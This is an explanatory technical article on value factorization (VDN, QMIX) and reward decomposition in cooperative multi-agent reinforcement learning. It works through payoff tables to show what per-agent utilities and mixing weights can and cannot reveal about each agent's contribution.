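# Value factorization and reward decomposition as explanations of agent teams

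## What are value factorization and reward decomposition, and what might an observer read in them?

Value factorization and reward decomposition are techniques in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (an *agent*) learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Both techniques replace a single learned estimate of future reward with several numbers. Value factorization computes a team's estimate from one number per agent. Reward decomposition splits the estimate into one number per kind of reward, such as points for deliveries and penalties for collisions.

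An observer might naturally read either set of numbers as an explanation and conclude, if agent 2 has the highest number, that agent 2 did the work. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the training procedure forces each number to be, which differs a good deal between the two techniques.

### One reward for the whole team

In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) sets out the standard model. At each step, the world is in a state $s$, and all agents act simultaneously. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ using only its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. Together, these actions form the *joint action* $\mathbf{a}$. The world then moves to a new state, each agent gets a new private observation, and the team gets a single numerical reward $r$. *Multi-agent Reinforcement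 Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) explains that sharing a reward is practical because designers often find it hard to write one for each agent and trivial to write one for the whole team. For example, it is easy to score whether a warehouse shipped its orders, but much harder to work out which robot contributed to that score.

The central quantity is the action value $Q$. It is the reward the team can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ now and follows its policy (its rule for choosing actions) from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less:

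$$Q^\pi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\ \Big|\ \mathbf{h}_t=\mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{a}_t=\mathbf{a}\Big]$$

The *team value*, $Q_{tot}$, is the learned estimate of this quantity. In a one-step game there are no future rewards to add, so the action value is the expected payoff.

Learning $Q_{tot}$ directly quickly becomes harder as agents are added, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially. In the small maze games of *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), each agent has eight actions, so two agents have 64 joint actions and five would have 32,768. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even a well-learned joint value offers no obvious way for one agent to choose its own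 action from its own observations.

A shared reward also doesn't show which agents' actions produced it. Working this out is the *credit assignment problem*, and it makes learning harder as well as understanding. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two football players who learn together, with goals as the team reward. If one becomes the better scorer, the result is worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting (the "lazy agent" problem). Having each agent learn alone from the team reward causes a different problem, because each is then rewarded for things a teammate did out of its sight.

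### Splitting the team value by agent

Value factorization belongs to a family of methods called *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state. After training, each agent must act using only its own history.

Each agent $i$ has a neural network that computes a *utility* $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each of its actions. A function called the *mixing network*, or mixer, combines the utilities of the chosen actions into $Q_{tot}$. Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted team value at the next step, and uses the error to adjust all the networks at once. The mixer is not used after training. Each agent then takes the action to which its own network assigns the highest utility.

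In a value decomposition network (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, the mixer is a plain sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

QMIX allows any combination, linear or not, that never lowers the team value when a utility rises. The combination may change with the state:

$$Q_{tot}=f_s\big(Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

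The argument for this looser rule in *QMIX* (2018) was that agents do not need a full additive split in order to act alone. They only need their separate choices to agree with the joint one. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, stated that requirement formally as *individual-global-max*, or IGM:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

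This means that if each agent takes the action that is best by its own utility, the team takes the joint action that is best by the team value. Summing the utilities guarantees this, and so does QMIX's rule, though Son and colleagues show that neither is necessary.

IGM constrains only which action has the highest utility for each agent. Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten, or adding 100 to all of them, doesn't change which action that is, so IGM gives no meaning to the size of a utility. It also ties the utilities to the *learned* team value. If that estimate is wrong, the agents can coordinate perfectly on a bad joint action.

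The word "utility" is deliberate. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) uses the term "per-agent utilities" where Sunehag and colleagues wrote of value functions. Amato explains that the distinction matters because a VDN utility does not estimate any particular expected return. Sunehag and colleagues acknowledged this from the start. No agent in their system receives an individual reward, and they do not require any $Q_i$ to be the action value of a specific reward.

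Earlier researchers also split team values, but their methods needed more information in advance. In 2002, Guestrin and colleagues broke a global reward into local terms along a *coordination graph*, whose edges record which agents need to coordinate. Someone had to supply the graph, which can require considerable knowledge of the task. Rashid and colleagues describe VDN and QMIX as the extreme case of such a graph, with no edges at all. Without edges, each agent can act without consulting the others, but the team may struggle on tasks where agents need to consult each other.

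### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Reward decomposition starts from the reward itself. Before training, the designer writes it as a sum of named components, and the action value then splits the same way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives both formulas:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a),\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Each *component value* $Q_c$ is the expected discounted future reward of component $c$. The second formula follows from the first because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, provided that every component value describes the same policy $\pi$. The formulas are for a single agent, but they also apply to a team if $a$ is the joint action.

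One of Sunehag and colleagues' games, Fetch, shows how the two splits relate. Two players collect objects and carry them back to a drop point. The team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off. Suppose that player 1 completes a round trip and picks up a second object, while player 2 completes one round trip. Without discounting, the team has 19 points. Splitting the total by player gives 11 for player 1 and 8 for player 2, while splitting it by kind of reward gives 9 for pick-ups and 10 for drop-offs.

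The arithmetic is equally easy in both cases, but the learning problems differ. A designer who decomposes the reward records the pick-up and drop-off points separately, so each $Q_c$ learns from its own reward signal and has a definite correct value. VDN is trained only on the total of 19, and nothing in its training data assigns 11 of those points to player 1.

Reward decomposition, too, was used for learning and control before it was used for explanation. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars gave separate learners separate rewards, summed their $Q$-functions and chose the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues turned reward decomposition into an explanation method in 2019, with two devices that Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) summarize in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions component by component, and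 the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens that comparison to the components that decide it. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested component values on people and found that they helped participants identify an agent's priorities.

Surveys disagree about how much such a display explains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that looking at the type of reward an agent seeks to maximize is enough to understand its choice of action. The 2022 survey with the same main title is more reserved. It says that reward-based explanations may help laypeople see how objectives influence decisions, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on them.

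The literature does not always distinguish between dividing credit among agents and dividing reward by purpose. Qing and colleagues discuss the first under the heading of reward decomposition. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list agent contribution and reward decomposition as separate problems and warn about arbitrary decompositions. Separating them is more useful here because the two divisions explain different things.

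### Two small payoff tables

Two one-step games show most of what can go right and wrong. In each, two agents choose actions at the same time, and the team receives the payoff in the matching cell.

Table A is an invented example with additive payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 7 | 3 |

Agent 1 earns the team 3 more points by playing A than by playing B, whatever agent 2 does (10 instead of 7, or 6 instead of 3). Agent 2 earns the team 4 more points by playing A, whatever agent 1 does. Each agent can therefore choose A without knowing the other's choice, and the team scores highest when both do.

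Table B comes from Son and colleagues, who used it to test factorization methods:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | -12 | -12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | -12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | -12 | 0 | 0 |

AA is best here as well, but agent 1's best action now depends on what agent 2 plays. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 does best with A, which scores 20 points more than B. If agent 2 plays B or C, agent 1 should avoid A, which then scores 12 points less than B. A utility $Q_1$ holds only one number for A and one for B, so it can't represent both differences.

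Amato has this situation in mind when he says that QMIX's factorization should fail where an agent's choice depends on what others do at the same moment. If each agent's utility is 1 for A and 0 for every other action, both agents play A, which is the right joint action for Table B. These utilities satisfy IGM for the true payoffs, but neither a sum nor any other mixer that obeys QMIX's rule can combine them to reproduce those payoffs.

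### Four things an observer may want to know

An observer may look at a trained team's numbers to answer any of four questions, and a number that helps answer one can be useless for another.

The easiest thing to read from an agent's utilities is which action it will take. If an agent always picks the action with the highest utility, its choice is predictable by construction, but the action may still be a poor one. Son and colleagues trained VDN on Table B for 20,000 steps of purely random play, so that it met every cell many times. Agent 1's highest utility ended up on C and agent 2's on B. An observer could predict both choices exactly from these utilities, but together the choices earn 0 when 8 was available.

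An observer may also ask *how much an agent contributed*, which can only be measured against a baseline. The *difference reward* is the team's result minus the result had the agent been absent or taken a default action. With B as the default, the difference rewards at AA in Table A are 3 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. At AA in Table B they are 20 each, so they total 40 although the payoff is 8. This total is correct because each agent was indispensable, but an agent's contribution in this sense is not its share of the payoff. An observer who wants shares that add up needs another measure, such as the *Shapley value*, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could assemble.

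Neither table shows *what the team was pursuing*. The -12 in Table B might stand for a collision, wasted fuel or a missed deadline, and splitting it between two agents will not reveal which. Only a split into named components could, and only if the designer had included a component for that cause.

Last, an observer may want to know *what would change if the agent acted otherwise*. In a one-step game, the observer can change one agent's action, hold the teammates' actions fixed, and read the new payoff from the table. In Table B, agent 1's switch to B lowers the team's payoff by 20 points from AA but raises it by 12 from AB. The difference reward makes this comparison with the default as the alternative action. In a longer game, teammates may respond on the next step, so the team value is defined for one changed joint action now and the usual policy afterwards.

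### What researchers have claimed for the utilities

Sunehag and colleagues plotted two agents' utilities over a game of Fetch, alongside the moments when each player scored. Each agent's utility rose and fell with that agent's own events. For example, agent 2's utility spiked just before agent 2 dropped off an object. The researchers concluded that the system had learned to "autonomously decompose the joint Q-function into sensible components". *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) similarly describes VDN as learning to credit individual agents for the team's return, according to how well each agent's situation and action predict that return.

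The Fetch plot is real evidence, but it covers only one game and is not compared numerically with measured contributions. The game also suits the method, because every reward comes from one identifiable player's pick-up or drop-off. This makes the task more like Table A than Table B, although the players still have to keep out of each other's way.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues take the opposite view of VDN, QMIX and a third method, COMA, in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023). They write that "explainability is difficult" because these systems train end-to-end through function approximators (in practice, neural networks), so one cannot easily connect a particular agent's actions with rewards that arrive over time. This objection is rather broad, since it would apply equally to component values, which also come from neural networks. Amato makes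 a narrower but stronger objection to VDN. He notes that a $Q_i$ can be any value in the sum, so a network could fit every payoff in Table A without error, and the fit would still not determine how many of the 10 points at AA are assigned to agent 1.

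## What does an agent's utility in a VDN team measure?

Training a VDN determines how much the team gains or loses, on average, when an agent switches between two of its own actions, but not how much of the team value belongs to each agent. That average depends on what the teammates were doing in the training data, so it can change when the data change.

### Only the sum meets the reward

For one recorded step, VDN training minimizes the squared error

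$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')-\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ stands for the agents' histories one step later. The reward $r$ appears once, and only the sum of the utilities has to match it. Suppose that two agents play AA in Table A while their utilities for A stand at 2 and 3. The sum is 5, the payoff is 10, and the sum is therefore 5 too low. Both utilities get the same push upward, because the error is equally sensitive to each of them. Nothing in the calculation depends on which agent earned the points.

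Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN to overcome the lazy agent problem and the misleading rewards that independent learners receive. On seven two-player maze tasks, with ten runs each, VDN teams did much better than teams with a single central learner or with independent learners. But in the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, VDN players with separate networks still had the lazy agent problem, and sharing one network between them helped.

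In the same paper, Sunehag and colleagues give a reason to expect meaningful utilities. If the team reward is a sum of two parts, one depending on player 1's observation and action and the other on player 2's, then the team's action value splits exactly into two expected returns. Each return can still depend on both players, since one may block the other's way, so VDN's utilities only approximate these returns. They conclude that the architecture encourages this split where it is possible.

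That argument shows that VDN can represent a sensible split, but not that training will find it. Suppose each payoff in Table A is the sum of two individual rewards. Agent 1 earns 9 points for A and 6 for B, while agent 2 earns 1 for A and loses 3 for B. The four totals are 10, 6, 7 and 3. They would be the same if agent 1 earned 5 for A and 2 for B, and agent 2 earned 5 for A and 1 for B. VDN receives only the totals, so it cannot distinguish between these two splits.

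### A formula for the utility

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out exactly what remains open. They studied an idealized version of VDN training that alternates between two steps. The first computes a target $y$ for every joint action, which is the reward plus the discounted team value at the next step. The second finds the utilities whose sum best fits those targets by least squares over a fixed dataset. In a one-step game, $y$ is the payoff.

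When every agent sees the full state $s$, their Theorem 1 reduces to

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big]+w_i(s),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(s)=0$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and both averages follow the frequencies in the dataset.

The first term is the average team reward when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, whatever its teammates do. In a one-step game, an independent learner, which predicts the team reward from its own action alone, would learn this average.

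The second term keeps the sum of utilities from counting the same points several times. If each of the $n$ agents' utilities were just that agent's average outcome, the sum would contain the overall average $n$ times instead of once. The second term removes the $n-1$ extra copies by subtracting an equal share of them from each agent's utility.

The third term, $w_i$, is arbitrary because any amount can move from one agent's utilities to another's as long as the total stays the same. The equal deduction in the second term is therefore only a convention, that of setting every $w_i$ to zero.

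Wang and colleagues interpret the first two terms as a form of counterfactual credit assignment, because they compare an agent's action with a baseline of usual behaviour. They also note that if all joint actions earn the same reward, the classical difference reward gives each agent 0, whereas VDN gives each agent $1/n$ of the reward. VDN's split suits $Q$-learning, which needs the utilities to add up to the whole team value, but it makes the utilities awkward for an observer to interpret. In a two-agent game where the reward is always 10, each agent could have a utility of 5 although neither agent's choice affects the reward.

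The researchers suggest ignoring $w_i$ because it cancels in the sum and never changes which action an agent prefers. That is right for controlling a team. But for the same reasons, $w_i$ also drops out of the targets for later training, so further training will not correct it. Anyone who reads the utilities as shares of credit is therefore including $w_i$ in those shares.

The theorem assumes that the agents chose their actions independently, given what each observed, and that every action had some chance of occurring. It also assumes that an agent's current observation always reveals the underlying state. Wang and colleagues prove that a formula without either assumption would also solve a much broader class of least-squares problems that has no known general solution, so they consider such a formula unlikely.

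Ordinary VDN training can violate both conditions. Players in Fetch see only a small window of the maze, and different places can look identical. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use history. Wang and colleagues reply that some popular benchmarks come close to their setting. In small StarCraft battles, for instance, each living unit can see nearly all the others.

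Failures of the independence assumption are harder to notice. VDN usually trains on a store of past experience, which mixes steps from early and late in training. If both agents favoured B at first and A later, their stored actions are correlated even though they chose independently at every step. The formula is exact for the one-step tables below under the stated data, but only a guide for longer games.

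### Table A: the differences are fixed and the shares are not

If both agents choose A and B equally often in the data, the formula subtracts 3.25 from each agent's average outcomes. This is half of 6.5, the average payoff over all four cells of Table A.

| | Average payoff | Utility if $w_1=w_2=0$ | Utility if $w_1=4.25$, $w_2=-4.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | 4.75 | 9 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 5 | 1.75 | 6 |
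| **Agent 2 plays A** | 8.5 | 5.25 | 1 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | 4.5 | 1.25 | -3 |

Both sets of utilities reproduce all four payoffs exactly. At AA, the first set assigns slightly more than half of the 10 points to agent 2, while the second assigns nine-tenths to agent 1. More data from the same game could not distinguish the two sets. The -3 in the last row doesn't mean that agent 2 harms the team by playing B, since the first set gives the same action a positive utility.

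Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities does not change the gap between its utilities for A and B. Agent 1's utility is 3 points higher for A than for B in both columns, and agent 2's is 4 points higher. These gaps are in units of team payoff, so an observer can compare them between agents and conclude that agent 2's choice matters more here.

Because Table A is additive, the gaps also stay the same when the data changes. If each agent plays A 90% of the time, the formula with $w_i=0$ gives agent 1 utilities of 4.95 and 1.95, and agent 2 utilities of 5.05 and 1.05. The levels have changed, but the gaps are still 3 and 4.

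The gaps between an agent's utilities depend on which joint actions the agents have explored. Suppose the data contain only AA and BB. Utilities of 5 for A and 1.5 for B, for both agents, then fit every recorded payoff perfectly and give each agent a gap of 3.5. But the data determine only that the two gaps total 7, so any other split of that total would fit equally well.

### What picks one split in practice

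A finished training run produces one particular set of utilities, so something must have determined $w_i$. At least three things could have done so, and none of them has much to do with which agents earned the points.

*Observations that vary independently* leave less room for arbitrary shifts. Suppose that both agents can see the same light, which is either red or blue, while they play Table A. The split can then change with the colour. For example, we can add 4.25 to agent 1's utilities under red and subtract 2 under blue, with opposite changes for agent 2. Suppose instead that each agent sees only its own light, and that the two lights change independently. Agent 1's shift under red must cancel agent 2's shift whether agent 2 sees red or blue, so agent 2's shift must be the same for both colours. By the same reasoning, so must agent 1's. The only shift still possible is to add one constant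 to all of one agent's utilities and subtract it from all of the other's.

In the Fetch plot, each player's utility rose before that player's own pick-ups and drop-offs. To the extent that the two players' situations varied independently, an arbitrary shift could not have created those spikes. The plot is therefore decent evidence that VDN linked each upcoming reward to the player whose situation predicted it. It is much weaker evidence about the relative heights of the two players' curves, because a constant could still be added to one and subtracted from the other without changing their sum.

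*Shared parameters* can also remove the freedom to shift a constant between the agents' utilities. If both agents use the same network and receive the same input, their utilities must be identical. Sunehag and colleagues' Fetch plot comes from a VDN with shared weights. But sharing can hide real differences between the agents. In Table A, a shared network with no input that distinguishes the agents must assign AB and BA the same value, although their payoffs are 6 and 7. With uniform data, its best fit is 5 for A and 1.5 for B. Each agent then gets exactly half of the value at AA, and the fit loses the real difference between the agents' gaps from A to B.

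Sunehag and colleagues encountered a practical form of this problem in Checkers, a game in which one player scores 10 points for an apple and the other scores 1. Shared weights worked poorly because the players' values differed so much in size. Designers can restore the distinction between agents by adding each agent's identity to its input, as Sunehag and colleagues did. The network can then compute different utilities for different agents, which brings back the arbitrary constant.

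*Initialization* determines whatever is still undetermined. This is easiest to see when each agent stores its utilities in a table instead of a neural network. Every training step adds the same amount to one entry in each agent's table, so the difference between the two tables' totals never changes. If all entries start at 0, training on Table A ends at the first set of utilities above, with 4.75 and 5.25 for AA. If agent 1's entries start at 8.5 and agent 2's at 0, training ends at the second set, with 9 and 1. Agent 1 would then appear to earn nine-tenths of the credit because of its starting values.

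Learning rates also affect the split. If both agents' tables start at 0 and agent 1's changes three times as much as agent 2's at each step, agent 1 ends up with 6.375 of the 10 points. Neural networks spread their updates less evenly than tables, so the split is harder to predict, but the error being minimized constrains it no more than it does with tables.

### Table B: the utility depends on the partners

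No sum of per-agent utilities can reproduce Table B, because agent 1's switch from B to A gains 20 points if agent 2 plays A and loses 12 otherwise. The closest fit therefore depends on how often each case occurs in the data.

With uniform data, the average reward is -5.33 for A and -4 for B or C. The overall average is -4.44, so the formula with $w_i=0$ adds 2.22 to each action's average. Each agent's utility is then -3.11 for A and -1.78 for B or C. If each agent instead plays A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each in the same game, the utilities become 3.84 for A and -12.96 for B or C.

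| Joint action | True payoff | Sum of utilities, uniform data | Sum of utilities, A played 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | -6.22 | 7.68 |
| Exactly one plays A | -12 | -4.89 | -9.12 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | -3.56 | -25.92 |

The uniform fit is poor everywhere. It leaves more than 98% of the variance in the payoffs unexplained and ranks the best joint action last. The second fit is good for AA, which makes up 81% of its data, but very poor for the cells without A, which make up 1%, because errors on rare cells add little to the least-squares loss.

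The gap between A and B now has a less convenient meaning than in Table A. If agent 2 plays A with probability $p$ in the data, agent 1's gap is

$$Q_1(A)-Q_1(B)=20p-12(1-p)$$

This is the average effect of agent 1's switch over agent 2's recorded behaviour. It is positive when $p$ exceeds 3/8. Uniform play has $p=1/3$, just below that threshold, so agent 1's preference would have reversed if agent 2 had played A slightly more often. From utilities of -3.11 for A and -1.78 for B, an observer can conclude that A did worse than B when paired with agent 2's recorded actions, but not that A is a bad action.

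During normal training, the utilities also affect which data the agents collect. Agents that explore uniformly at first will learn to prefer B or C, play A less often, and so collect more evidence against A. Agents that already coordinate on A will keep seeing it do well. Wang and colleagues show more generally that if agents mostly follow their current utilities and explore only a little, VDN's idealized training has at least one stable solution that produces the best joint policy. This guarantee is local, so a team has to start near that solution to benefit from it.

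In longer games, fitting errors enter the next round of targets and can do more harm. Wang and colleagues built a game with two agents, two states and two actions. If the data are uniform and the discount factor exceeds 0.8, the idealized VDN values for this game grow without limit from any starting point. An ordinary neural-network VDN also diverged on it, but training was stable when the agents generated their own data with exploration rates of 0.1 or 0.01. On nine StarCraft maps, VDN also performed poorly when it learned from a fixed store of games, even though another VDN had produced those games during its own training.

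### How large the errors were in larger games

*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) measures such errors in one-step games for six agents. The researchers trained small neural networks on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, repeated each experiment ten times, and compared the learned team value with the true payoff of every joint action. VDN, one of the methods they tested, gave these results on five of the games:

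| Game | What earns the top payoff | Best joint actions found | Joint actions ranked correctly | Payoff lost by following the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | The team splits evenly between two actions | 5 of 20 | 21 of 64 | 1.7 of 3 |
| Platonia | Exactly one agent sends a message | 5 of 6 | 62 of 64 | 6 of 6 |
| Climb | All six choose the same risky action | 0 of 1 | 726 of 729 | 3 of 6 |
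| Penalty | All six match on one of two risky actions | 0 of 2 | 722 of 729 | 3 of 6 |
| Aloha | Three islands broadcast and none are neighbours | 0 of 2 | 27 of 64 | 6 of 6 |

In the dispersion game, VDN's mean squared error was 0.62, equal to the variance of the payoffs, so it did no better than a model that predicts the average payoff for every joint action. This is because neither action is better on average over the teammates' choices, so the formula gives each agent the same utility for both. In an evenly split team, any single switch lowers the payoff, so equal utilities don't mean that an agent's choice is unimportant.

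In the Platonia game, VDN ranked 62 of 64 joint actions correctly and still chose one of the worst. The team earns 6 points if exactly one agent sends a message and nothing otherwise. When teammates act at random, an agent does better on average by staying idle, because it is more likely that exactly one of the other five sends than that none does. The formula gives every agent a utility 0.75 points higher for idling than for sending. All six therefore stay idle and earn nothing, even though each utility correctly describes the average effect of one agent's choice in the training data.

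In the climb game, VDN's squared error averaged only 0.58 over all 729 joint actions but was 52.29 on the best one, which means its estimate was off by about 7.2 points on a payoff of 6. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the utilities describe the joint action the team should take.

Castellini and colleagues also trained independent learners, each of which predicted the team payoff with its own network. These learners lost exactly as much payoff as VDN in the Platonia, climb, penalty and Aloha games. As the formula would suggest, with uniform data in a one-step game, an independent learner's values and a VDN agent's utilities differ only by a constant, so both methods prefer the same actions. Training the sum of the utilities jointly improved the estimate of the team value but gave the agents no new information about how their choices interact.

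A sum suits some games much better. In the firefighting game, six agents each chose between two houses, and a second firefighter at a burning house added less than the first. VDN found 700 of the 779 best joint actions, with a mean squared error of 0.16. In the same training time, a single network that learned every joint action separately found 656, with an error of 1.29. Agents in this game need to coordinate only with the few others who can reach the same houses, so an agent's average effect is often close to its actual effect.

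Replacing the individual utilities with one term for every pair of agents fixed some of the failures. This version ranked all 64 joint actions correctly in the dispersion game and found the best joint action in the climb game, but it still failed on Platonia. It also loses VDN's appeal as an explanation, because a term shared by two agents cannot be read as the value of either agent's action.

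## What can be read from QMIX utilities and mixing weights?

An observer can read how each QMIX agent ranks its actions from that agent's utilities. With access to the mixer, the observer can also compute how much the estimated team value changes when one agent switches actions. The utilities and mixing weights have no fixed scale, so comparing them between agents is meaningless. When one agent's best action depends on what another agent does, QMIX cannot represent the true payoffs, so both the rankings and the computed changes may be badly wrong.

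### From utilities to a team value

In the design that Rashid and colleagues describe, each agent's network takes in the agent's latest observation and previous action, carries a memory of earlier steps, and outputs one utility per action. The utilities of the chosen actions go into the mixer, a small network with two layers. Most networks have the same weights at every step once training ends, but the mixer's weights change with the situation. Separate *hypernetworks* (networks that output the weights of another network) compute them from the state $s$:

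$$Q_{tot}=\mathbf{w}_2(s)^{\top}\,\sigma\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{b}_1(s)\big)+b_2(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the vector of utilities and $\sigma$ is a fixed increasing function. The hypernetworks that produce $W_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ take the absolute value of their outputs, so no weight is negative and raising a utility can never lower $Q_{tot}$. The biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $b_2$ also depend on the state but can have either sign.

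In QMIX, the team value must not fall when an agent's utility rises, but it may rise or fall with a feature of the state, such as an enemy's position. The state is brought in indirectly because, if it entered the mixer alongside the utilities, the same constraint would apply to its features.

QMIX uses the same squared error as VDN for training, but with the mixer's output in place of the plain sum. The team reward is still the only reward. Backpropagation through the mixer corrects each agent's utility in proportion to the slope $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$, which is always 1 in VDN but varies in QMIX.

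The final bias $b_2(s)$ makes it hard to divide the team value among the agents, because it can hold any part of that value and belongs to no agent. For Table A, agent 1's utilities could be 0 for A and -3 for B, and agent 2's could be 0 for A and -4 for B. A mixer that adds these utilities and a bias of 10 reproduces all four payoffs. At AA, both utilities are 0, so all 10 points come from the bias.

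### Non-negative weights do not show that agents help

The original paper, *QMIX*, assumes that every agent always contributes to the team's reward, and says that, for each agent, the method "learns the magnitude of its contribution in each state". The mixing weights, where a reader might look for that magnitude, are non-negative before training starts because the hypernetworks take an absolute value. They would therefore be non-negative even if the agents reduced the team's reward.

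Suppose a robot blocks a corridor and lowers its team's score by 5 points whatever it does. QMIX can represent this loss by lowering the bias by 5 while the robot's weights stay at zero or above. If one of the robot's actions does additional damage, the robot's network can give that action a low utility. The sign of a weight describes how the team's estimated value responds to the robot's utility, and training can shape that utility so that higher means better for the team.

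If all of an agent's weights in the first layer of QMIX's mixer are zero in some state, its choice of action has no effect on the estimated team value in that state. The converse does not hold, because an agent's choice also has no effect when its utilities are equal for all actions, even if its weights are large.

### Ten times the weight, a tenth of the utility

For a VDN team, an arbitrary constant can move between the agents' utilities. QMIX allows much more freedom. Take any strictly increasing function $g$, replace agent 1's utilities by $g(Q_1)$, and let the mixer apply the inverse of $g$ before doing what it did before:

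$$\tilde Q_1=g(Q_1),\qquad \tilde f_s(x,Q_2,\dots,Q_n)=f_s\big(g^{-1}(x),Q_2,\dots,Q_n\big)$$

The team value is the same for every joint action, and the new mixer still obeys QMIX's rule. The training error is therefore the same too. All three rows below reproduce Table A exactly, with a mixer that multiplies each utility by a weight and adds a bias:

| Agent 1's utilities (A, B) | Agent 1's weight | Agent 2's utilities (A, B) | Agent 2's weight | Bias | Weight times utility at AA (agent 1, agent 2) |
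|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | 1 | 5, 1 | 1 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 10 | 5, 1 | 1 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| 0, -0.3 | 10 | 5, 1 | 1 | 5 | 0, 5 |

In the middle row, agent 2's utility for A is ten times agent 1's, while agent 1's weight is ten times agent 2's. Ranking the agents by utility therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by weight, and neither order reflects anything about the game. Ranking them by slope has the same problem, because a linear mixer's slopes are its weights.

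Multiplying each weight by its utility does not solve the problem. The product is the same in the top two rows, but in the bottom row, shifting agent 1's utilities down and raising the bias to match changes agent 1's product at AA from 5 to 0.

With three or more actions, a curved $g$ also distorts the gaps within one agent's own utilities. If an agent's three actions add 0, 1 and 10 points to the team's payoff, utilities of 0, 9 and 10 can represent them, provided the mixer is nearly flat below 9 and steep between 9 and 10. An observer would see a near tie between the two best actions, although one is worth 9 points more.

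A real mixer has limited width and can only approximate some of these curves, but it can compensate exactly for a change of scale. Multiplying an agent's utilities by ten and dividing its first-layer weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, whatever the mixer's size. The scale that training produces depends on factors such as initial values and learning rates.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

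An increasing function preserves the order of its inputs, so each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same. The effect of swapping one agent's action also stays the same. An observer can compute this effect by holding the state and the teammates' actions fixed, replacing the agent's utility with that of another of its actions, and running the mixer again. In all three rows above, switching from A to B lowers the team value by 3 for agent 1 and by 4 for agent 2. These effects are in units of team payoff, so they can be compared between agents.

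Calculating swap effects requires the mixer and the state. Anyone who discards the mixer after training still has the rankings but can't calculate those effects.

In VDN, swapping one agent's action for another changes the estimated team value by the same amount whatever its teammates do, whereas in QMIX the amount may depend on their actions. Rashid and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which two agents earn 8 if both play B, 1 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Switching from A to B gains 7 points if the partner plays B but only 1 if the partner plays A. QMIX learned all four payoffs to two decimal places, while VDN estimated 6.51 instead of 8 when both play B and -1.87 instead of 0 when both play A.

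Such errors affect earlier decisions. Rashid and colleagues placed this game after a first step in which agent 1 chose between playing it and taking a guaranteed payoff of 7. VDN estimated the game's value at 6.51, so its team took the 7, while QMIX's team played the game and earned 8. Agent 2's action at the first step has no effect, and QMIX correctly assigned the same team value to both of its options.

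A single utility gap still can't express both effects of agent 1's switch. Only the mixer can supply the missing information.

### The scale can change from one situation to the next

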